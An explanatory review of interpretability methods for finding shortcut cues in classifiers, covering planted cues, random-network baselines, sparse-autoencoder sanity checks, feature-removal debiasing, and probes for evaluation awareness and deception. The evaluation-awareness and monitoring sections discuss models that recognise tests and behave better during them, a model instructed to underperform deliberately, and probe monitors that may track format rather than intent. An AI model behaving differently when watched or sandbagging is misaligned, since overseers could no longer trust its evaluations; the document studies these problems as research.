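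Other experiments vary the strength of the planted shortcut, which helps cover the cases that the 0.1 and 0.85 cut-offs leave out. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes models trained with a patch on a growing share of dog pictures. The more dog pictures had the patch, the less accurately the models recognised ships with the same patch. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), a new explanation method gave real concepts less importance as the model came to rely on a shortcut instead, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of three versions of a rival method tracked the change reliably on both datasets.

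### Laughter behind applause

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a method that doesn't need the auditor to guess the cue. They used real recordings in which two sounds naturally occur together. They trained one model on applause clips that all contained laughter, and a clean counterpart on applause clips without any. They did the same with four other pairs of sounds: dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech.

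The method silences short segments of a clip to find the parts that most affect the classifier's output. Six audio-language models describe the most important tenth of each clip, and a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts. A concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

Four of the five models recognised their target sound significantly less well when the accompanying sound was absent, so the researchers counted those four shortcuts as learned. The fifth, the dog model, did not rely on the clocks. The method named three of the four learned shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking), but for the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound".

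The wind may also have been the weakest shortcut. The bird model's recall, averaged over the bird and non-bird classes, fell from 0.889 to 0.713 on clips without wind. But the clean bird model's recall also fell, from 0.845 to 0.762, so those clips were probably harder. Subtracting that difference leaves a drop of about 0.09, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three shortcuts.

The method didn't report a planted cue for any model that hadn't learned it, but only one of these cases, the dog model, is clearly informative. That model trained on clips with clocks, and the method still didn't name them. The clean applause model's clips contained no laughter, so if the researchers explained the model on those clips, the method had no laughter to report.

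The method also produced some odd concepts, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog. Bolaños and colleagues attribute these to errors by the audio-language models. They interpret "crowd noise" as another shortcut, since 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels. The labels show an association between crowd noise and applause, but nobody removed the noise to test whether the classifier relied on it.

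### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Planting a shortcut requires training new models. A check that takes less compute is to run the explanation method on a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing about the task, so its explanations should differ from the trained model's. If they look the same, they probably reflect the input or the method rather than what the trained model learned.

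*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis used many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper reviews similar results in AI, where heatmaps, probes and sparse autoencoders have all produced plausible explanations of random networks.

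It proposes a significance test. First, choose a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. Calculate it for the trained network, then for B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe scores 80 per cent on the trained network and at least as high on 7 of 100 random copies (the numbers are invented). Then p = 8/101, or about 0.08, which isn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Twenty random copies are enough to reach that level, but only if the probe scores higher on the trained network than on every copy.

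The paper applies this test to probes for sentiment in BERT. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random copies only in the middle layers. In another language model, probes for the location of places clearly beat those on random copies in the final layers.

Unlike a dead fish, a random network passes on much of its input. A probe can still find the word "terrible" in the activations after random layers, and could presumably find a hospital tag on an X-ray too. The test therefore separates what the network has learned to compute from what was already in the input. A failed test doesn't show that the trained model ignores the cue, since a model can rely on information that it merely passes on.

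Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is right, because several explanations may fit equally well. The paper gives the example of a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, so someone who tested only one this way would wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 reveals its role, because the output changes to 1.

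The paper also answers several objections. Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics, but many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines for probes, are statistical. Others would judge an explanation by its practical usefulness. The paper supports this aim but argues that a test of usefulness also needs a random baseline.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

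Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction. They fixed the encoder at random values in one baseline and the decoder in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep at least 0.8 cosine similarity to its random starting point.

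They report that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on three standard tests, with scores out of 1:

| Test | Trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model describe when a feature is active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Can a single feature detect a concept such as sentiment? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can changing features alter one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds because it can still learn a great deal. The main experiments used activations with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any useful direction and still meet the constraint.

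The fully frozen versions usually did worse. With a frozen decoder, the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version. Only about 30 per cent of features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for description. But in one setting, the frozen decoder matched the trained version at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. An auditor who searches a large autoencoder for a "hospital tag" feature could find such a chance match.

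Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders missed the rare features, so they could also miss a shortcut that affects only a few inputs.

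The researchers explicitly present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the tool itself. That seems right, because the results show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a feature is real. A particular feature can still be real, and someone can test it by changing it and observing the output.

Some of the scores are too lenient. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds only to pets. If people see only the pictures that activate it most, "animal" fits as well as "pet", because every pet is an animal. The researchers tested 18 measures by deleting half of the correct labels or adding extra ones, either of which should lower the score. Only five measures passed both tests.

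### What an overseer should ask for

An explanation is a reason to test for a cue. To accept that a model uses the cue, an overseer needs the result of an intervention, and that result would be sufficient even if no explanation method had found anything. The minimum is:

- **A precise description of the cue.** Two people, or a program, should be able to agree on whether an input contains it.
- **The effect of adding or removing it.** The report should give the share of outputs that changed, the number of inputs and the margin of error. If 17 of 20 pictures switch class, the spurious score is 0.85, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent.
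- **A control edit.** An equally large change that leaves the cue alone, such as a blank patch, should have much less effect.

If the cue is hard to edit, existing examples can provide weaker evidence. Before editing anything, Ravuru and Srivastava selected training examples that contained a cue but whose correct label was not the one the cue suggested. They checked whether the model gave the suggested label more often on these than on examples without the cue. They treated this only as a screening step, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

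When a developer offers an explanation as evidence, the overseer should also ask for the same explanation of a clean model and of a network with random weights. If the heatmap marks the tag for all three, it isn't evidence that any of them uses the tag.

A claim that a model has no shortcuts needs evidence that the explanation method would have found them. The developer should plant cues of several kinds and strengths in copies of the model and report how many the method found. Finding one kind of cue doesn't mean the method will find another. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, heatmaps revealed a visible tag but missed a blur, so testing them only with the tag would not have exposed the problem.

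## Evaluation-awareness probes: explanations with artifacts in their own training data

A linear probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut from its own training data and appear to detect a concept when it is only detecting the shortcut. Probes for *evaluation awareness*, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use, are an example.

Developers run safety tests to predict how a model will behave once people use it. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards, which would make the results too reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results would not have been reliable.

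The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the best models in that study reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. AUROC, the area under the curve used earlier for the X-ray probes, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one.

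But asking a model about tests may make it treat the situation as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at the model's activations instead.

### How researchers build the probes

Nguyen and colleagues worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their simplest training set used pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it knew it was being evaluated. One prompt in each pair ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The probe is the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of prompt, scaled to length 1:

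d = (h̄_test − h̄_real) / ‖h̄_test − h̄_real‖.

To score a new prompt, the researchers multiplied each token's activation by d and averaged the results. They then used a threshold to classify the prompt as a test or real use.

Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and scored them on a standard collection of prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.829, and the simple yes-or-no probe reached 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, and the number of special characters gave 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features and not just spurious correlations.

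Those two baselines were too weak to support that conclusion. In that collection, the "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that a classifier given only the words in each prompt separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. A good score on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the form of the text.

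Nguyen and colleagues' own results hinted at the problem. Their probe gave test-like scores to some real users' maths questions that looked like benchmark problems. It also classified as test-like every prompt from an insider-trading test and 94.2 per cent of those from a test of deliberate underperformance. The researchers took the safety-test results as a sign that models may recognise when they are being tested, but the probe could have been responding to the prompts' layout.

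### Crossing purpose with format

Devbunova separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. The usual training set contrasts benchmark questions with chat messages, so format perfectly predicts whether a prompt is an evaluation or a real request, just as the source of an X-ray could predict COVID-19.

Devbunova added the two missing combinations. To create real requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations, as conversational evaluation prompts.

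The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. A second probe, the paired probe, learned from all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations:

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual | evaluation | conversation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
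| User messages | real use | conversation | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten user messages | real use | benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe is nearly perfect on benchmark questions and user messages. Only the other two rows show that its predictions follow the format.

Several checks support this reading. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the user messages, so the probe could not have learned to use length. When the language model rewrote the messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none as evaluations, so the cue was the template and not the tone. The probe also misclassified between 94.3 and 94.6 per cent of the messages rewritten into the template at every layer reported.

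Both probes were the same kind of classifier and used the same model's activations. Only their training examples differed, so the standard probe's errors came from its training data.

The drop from 94.5 to 7.2 per cent makes the paired probe look better than it is, because only that probe had been trained on other rewritten messages. The paired probe may have learned to recognise the four sources rather than the purpose of a prompt, for example from the phrasing of the language model that did the rewriting.

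### What this leaves open about the model

Devbunova tested only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and acknowledges that some of the prompts are proxies. The MuTual lines are the weakest part of the design because they are the first turns of casual conversations, without the question that made the dialogue a test. Nobody could tell from such a line that it came from a test, so classifying it as real use is hardly a mistake. The paired probe probably scored 100 per cent by detecting MuTual's style.

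Both probes also classified all 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as real use. Those requests resemble what a malicious user might type, so this may not be an error either. But the result is little evidence that the paired probe had learned a general concept of evaluation.

Devbunova doesn't claim that models are unaware of being tested. A model may represent a prompt's purpose in a way that the standard probe missed. It may also infer the purpose from the format, which would be sensible because few real users send questions with four lettered answers. In that case, the standard probe would correctly detect which prompts the model takes to be tests, even when they came from real requests.

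There is some evidence that models rely on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 32 models classify Devbunova's prompts directly, and the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.491 on these prompts. It correctly classified most benchmark-format evaluations but almost none of the real requests in the same format. The MuTual lines must have lowered the scores, since their purpose isn't visible, but they can't explain the errors on rewritten requests.

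So the format shortcut may be in the model as well as in the probe. Devbunova's experiment shows that we can't infer from a probe's accuracy on the usual data that the model represents a prompt's purpose.

### The wording of the training prompts

Even when prompts share a format, the probes built from them can depend on the wording. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of presenting a task as real use. Each of the 36 pairs, wrapped around the same tasks, gave its own probe direction. Noël computed these directions for four sizes of Qwen2.5 and scored each one by how far its AUROC at the best layer was from 0.5.

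Earlier studies using such scores reached conflicting conclusions about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. In Noël's experiment, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.988 to 0.939. Correlations across four models can easily be extreme, but the sign also depended on the wording in two other model families. A researcher who uses only one wording could therefore conclude that awareness rises with model size or that it falls, depending on the wording chosen.

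Only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. To work out what would make the scores more reliable, Noël used a formula from educational and psychological measurement:

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_r/(kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi are the variances from models reacting differently to different wordings and to different batches of test items, and σ²_r is the remaining variance. k is the number of wordings, and n is the number of batches. With one wording and one batch, reliability is 0.018 out of 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

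Some of the published scores were also no better than those of a meaningless direction. Noël rebuilt the directions from an earlier study after randomly swapping the labels within the training pairs. These directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores, partly because picking the best of many layers raises any direction's score.

Heidari and colleagues matched their training prompts more closely than the usual contrast between benchmarks and chat does. The two prompts in each of their 16 pairs had the same style, length and topic, and differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator. In all six models they tested, the probe trained on these pairs separated prompts in an honesty benchmark from real chatbot conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They also report that random directions didn't account for this result.

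Because the training prompts were matched, the probe is unlikely to have learned benchmark format from them. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test prompts weren't matched and differed in topic, style and length. The direction could therefore have separated the test prompts by something other than purpose. Scoring it on Devbunova's rewritten requests would be a useful next test.

According to both studies, a single reading from such a probe is unreliable. Heidari and colleagues found AUROCs below 0.5 at several layers. They also found that a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models the probe's peak correlation was lower than that of random directions.

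Heidari and colleagues treat the direction as the model's representation of being evaluated, but Noël's experiment suggests that it may depend heavily on wording. Two directions built from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings averaged only 0.37. Sixteen new pairs with other phrases might therefore produce quite a different direction. Neither result shows that models lack a representation of being tested, and Noël leaves that question open.

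### Neurons and features that seem to have a meaning

Researchers can run into the same problem without training a probe. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with four collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

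Each interpretation looked convincing until the researchers switched to a different collection. On average, the neurons they examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions did as well as neurons. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82 per cent of the top-ten lists for random directions, compared with 80 per cent for neurons and 14 per cent for randomly drawn sentences.

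Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, but the topic depends on which dataset the researcher searched. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can mislead in a similar way. To find "reasoning features", researchers compare step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and pick the features that respond more to the solutions. But the solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the top 100 candidate features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words each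 feature responds to most into ordinary text.

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates responded, including those with small effects. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 per cent responded strongly. For 248 of the features that had not responded, a language model then tried to write ordinary text that activated the feature and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature did not activate. None of the 248 passed, though a feature that tracks reasoning but sometimes misfires could also fail such a demanding test.

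The data aren't the only cause here, because sparse autoencoders are also biased towards simple cues. In Ma and colleagues' simplified model, an activation h consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a varied part spread over many directions. The autoencoder picks the code z that minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of W are perpendicular feature directions of length 1. This shrinks every component of h by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero.

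In an invented example, suppose the cue has strength 1 and the varied part also has total strength 1, spread over 100 directions, so that each direction has a typical strength of 0.1. With λ = 0.6, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7 and fewer than one in 300 of the other components survive, so the code retains the word but almost nothing else about the reasoning.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. Each type came from a different dataset, so the probe could have been detecting the dataset instead. When the researchers removed information about the source from the activations, accuracy fell to chance, as it had to, because source and reasoning type were the same label. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's accuracy is uninformative,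 but it does not show that the model reasons in the same way in all three cases.

### Detecting a concept and acting on it

Even a probe with flawless training data can detect a concept that the model hardly uses, as with patient sex in the balanced chest X-ray model. A model has to process a question's layout to answer it, so the activations will encode the layout whether or not it affects how safely the model behaves. Showing that a model acts on a concept requires changing the activations and observing its behaviour.

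Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what the model uses. They ranked the SAE features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct twice, first by how closely each feature aligned with an existing probe for true and false statements, then by how strongly the model's choice between "true" and "false" depended on it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

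They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. On average over five runs, removing 23 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 10.5 per cent of the answers. Removing 23 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9 per cent, and removing 23 random features changed 1.0 per cent. The shared features were bound to have a large effect because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The more informative result is that features the probe weighted heavily could have so little effect.

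Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Adding the direction from an evaluation-awareness probe to the model's activations recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. They suspect that the model didn't use the representation they had found. Some SAE features recovered up to 25 per cent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22 per cent, so partial recovery is weak evidence of what a feature means.

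Nayan and colleagues had more success when they changed three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once. Their direction shifted the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and random directions had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour. But pushing the model towards "evaluation" made it less safe, whereas telling models that a grader would assess the response reduced their compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points on average. These results are hard to reconcile if the direction simply represents the belief that a test is under way.

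### Monitors built on probes

Developers can use probes to monitor a model's activations while it works and flag signs of deception or sabotage. Such a monitor must be correct even when the usual cues are missing or misleading, but it doesn't need to read the features that drive the model's behaviour.

Standard accuracy can't establish this, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a simple example. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and let N be the same for an irrelevant cue. Compare the scores

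s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1.

Every example with the concept scores at least 1 on s₂, and every example without it scores at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but s₂ also changes when only the cue changes.

The same thing happens with real probes. Klein trained probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which gender matched the stereotype 90 per cent of the time. On one model, 65 probes were statistically as accurate as the best one. Editing only the person's gender moved these probes' scores by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between the average scores for surgeons and nurses. With balanced training data, the systematic shift mostly disappeared.

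Klein also tested a low-effort precaution for developers who can't balance the data. Someone labels the suspected cue in a set of development examples, and the developer picks the probe that does best on the examples where the cue and the concept don't match. For the biographies, this reduced the average shift from 22 to 13 per cent and lowered AUROC by only 0.001.

Deception probes also depend heavily on their training prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6 per cent of the variation in probe performance to the choice of prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well they separate the intended concept from spurious ones.

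Probes can still make good monitors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on up to 152,980 examples. When set to raise false alarms 1 per cent of the time, the best probe for each model flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. The probes' performance was still improving at the largest amount of data. But more data doesn't remove an artifact that is present throughout the data, so developers still have to report results on examples that break the likely associations.

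For evaluation awareness, those examples are tests that look like real use and real requests that look like tests. They matter because Nguyen and colleagues suggest using probe scores to rewrite safety tests automatically until they seem authentic. If the probe tracks format, this could only turn the tests into chat messages, and the model might recognise them as tests as easily as before.

Real deployment data provide a better comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses coding tasks that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute collected from their colleagues' everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With these data, the researchers can check whether a model distinguishes tests from real work based on the task or the software environment around it, and so learn which of the two they need to make more realistic.

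## Text classifiers with readable internal features: finding a cue and removing it

If a probe reads a language model's raw activations, nobody can tell from its weights that it is detecting benchmark format. If a classifier's inputs are SAE features instead, a person can look up what the most heavily weighted features respond to, and may recognise a cue that no one had thought to test for. Researchers have also repaired classifiers by switching off the SAE features that carry the cue.

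### Male professors and female nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried finding and removing a cue using Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

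They then tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and male and female nurses. It gave the right profession for 61.9 per cent of the biographies. If "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", it gave the right gender for 87.4 per cent.

Let a be the classifier's accuracy on people who fit the training pattern, and b its accuracy on male nurses and female professors. Profession accuracy is then P = (a + b)/2 and gender accuracy is G = (a + 1 − b)/2, which gives

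a = P + G − ½ and b = P − G + ½.

The classifier had mostly learned to detect gender, so it was right about 99 per cent of the people who fitted the pattern and about 25 per cent of those who didn't.

The repair, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. **Measure each feature's effect.** Let m(x) be the classifier's loss on biography x. The effect of a feature is m(x with the feature set to zero) − m(x), which is large if the classifier needed the feature to get the label right. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effect from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.
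2. **Judge the features.** A person looks at the texts that activate each influential feature most, and at the words it makes more or less likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant.
3. **Switch off the irrelevant ones** by setting them to zero.
4. **Retrain the classifier (optional)** on the same biased biographies, with those features still off.

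These are the results on the balanced set, in per cent. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 in the gender column.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
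| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck, a rival method, classifies a biography using only how closely it matches a list of concepts. Marks and colleagues couldn't apply SHIFT to individual neurons because hardly any had a recognisable meaning. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick the neurons that contributed most to detecting gender. Even with this advantage, the neurons did worse than the features.

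Retraining helped even though the training data were as biased as before. Last-layer retraining, described earlier, needs a balanced dataset because the cue is still in the activations. Here most of the cue had been removed, so the new classifier had little to use except the profession.

### A judgement the data can't supply

Like the waterbird pictures, these biographies and labels could serve two tasks. If the task were to detect gender, the 55 features would be the relevant ones, so the person in step 2 has to decide which task is meant. Marks and colleagues stress that such a cue is a problem because nobody intended it, and that it may predict the label as well as the intended cue does.

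*Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, a post by one of the researchers, describes the general problem of deciding which of two classifiers to trust when they agree on every available example but reach their answers differently. One reader objected that SHIFT relied on outside data, because people interpreted the features using a large collection of web text in which some nurses are men. The researcher replied that some features respond only to female pronouns, which anyone could notice from the biased biographies alone. Those biographies couldn't strictly rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when she is a nurse, but that would be a strange feature.

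The reply is convincing for pronouns, but according to the post itself, the method will probably fail on harder cases. Suppose one classifier detects whether a statement is true and another detects whether clever people believe it. Features for "true" and "widely believed by experts" would respond to nearly the same texts, so judging the features would be as hard as judging the classifiers.

Even for gender and profession, judging whether a feature is related to the concept isn't easy to automate. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do this. They measured its agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After they adjusted the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for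 profession. The model tended to miss features related to a concept.

### Academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness

In Bias in Bios, the researchers created the bias on purpose, but *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary 2024 note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, describes a cue that Anthropic's interpretability team found by accident. The team was training a linear classifier on SAE features from synthetic examples to separate harmful requests about biology from harmless ones. When they looked at the texts behind its most important features, they found that a feature counting strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting.

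The formatting of a request has no obvious bearing on whether it is dangerous, so the researchers counted how often the feature was active in each dataset. In three synthetic sets it was active in 10 to 15 per cent of the requests, and a large majority of those were harmless. The classifier had correctly learned a real association between formatting and harmlessness from the data.

They then set the feature to zero and retrained. Performance fell on most of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on a set written by people. The fall shows that the classifier had used the feature and that the test sets contained the same association as the training set. The researchers also confirmed that the cue could change how harmful requests were classified, both by this classifier and by one trained on raw activations.

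The evidence suggests that the flaw is in the dataset. Two detectors with different inputs picked up the same cue, and the cue stopped being useful on text from another source. But a developer who looked only at the synthetic test scores would have wrongly concluded that the repair was a mistake.

### Editing the model, repairing the data, collecting more

Switching off a feature changes only one trained model. The association stays in the dataset, so the next model trained on that data may learn the cue again. Repairing the dataset protects later models too, but someone has to know what the cue is and find its traces.

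The data in Bias in Bios is easy to repair. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a test in which the researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies, then trained a new classifier on Pythia-70M's first layer. The classifier scored 93.7 per cent on profession and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The deletions left other gender clues, such as a nurse described as "the mother of two", but these evidently did little harm.

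This comparison depends on the layer. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5 per cent. Someone with only the biased biographies would have struggled to tell that layer 1 was the better choice.

The post also shows that SHIFT worked largely by removing words. Ten of its 55 features came from the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each word. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy on profession and 72.3 per cent on the worst group, compared with 84 and 58.5 per cent when the other 45 were switched off instead.

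The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too simple a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. That seems fair, because word deletion requires someone to suspect gender beforehand, whereas a list of influential features could reveal it. But the experiment gives little reason to think SHIFT would remove a cue that isn't tied to particular words. The post suggests harder tests, such as separating flattery from correctness in a reward model.

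Unlike the other two remedies, collecting new examples adds information about the task. A few hundred examples of male nurses and female professors would show that the label follows the profession, even if nobody had thought about gender. The other two remedies rely on a person's opinion that gender is irrelevant, and the data can't correct that opinion if it is wrong. For the biology detector, new examples would mean more requests written by people, which are slower to collect than synthetic ones.

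### Larger models and missing features

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, compared SHIFT with other methods on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These are the accuracies on the balanced biographies, in per cent:

| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
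| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT hardly improved profession accuracy on the 2B model. It removed the cue, since gender accuracy fell from 79.5 to 51.6 per cent. But by the formula above, accuracy on people who fitted the training pattern also fell, from about 99 to 74 per cent. The activations must still have contained information about the profession, because retraining on the same biased biographies raised accuracy to 94.2 per cent. The old classifier didn't give the remaining features suitable weights.

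This affects how to read a common score for feature removal. Karvonen and colleagues divide the accuracy gained by switching features off by the largest gain possible:

S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before).

Based on Yin and colleagues' figures for the 2B model, S is 0.13 before retraining and 0.96 after. A low score can therefore mean either that the cue is still there or that it is gone and the classifier needs retraining. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of this score, so developers who use it should also report accuracy on the unwanted cue.

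Simpler methods did nearly as well. The concept bottleneck came within a few points of retrained SHIFT on the 2B model and scored slightly higher than it on the 9B model's worst group. Yin and colleagues' method picks features by sparse linear regression on the activations, without gradients. After retraining, it scored 95.1 and 96.9 per cent on profession. On the 9B model it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent reading features.

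SHIFT can only remove a cue that the autoencoder represents. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cut their autoencoders for Pythia-70M to an eighth of their width to imitate ones that had missed some of the relevant concepts. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6 per cent after feature removal and 57.1 per cent after retraining. When they trained the narrow autoencoders further on text resembling five of the biographies, accuracy rose to 78.8 per cent after feature removal and 88.5 per cent after retraining. They used balanced data to help choose which features to remove, so the results show what was possible with these autoencoders but not whether a person would have found the same features.

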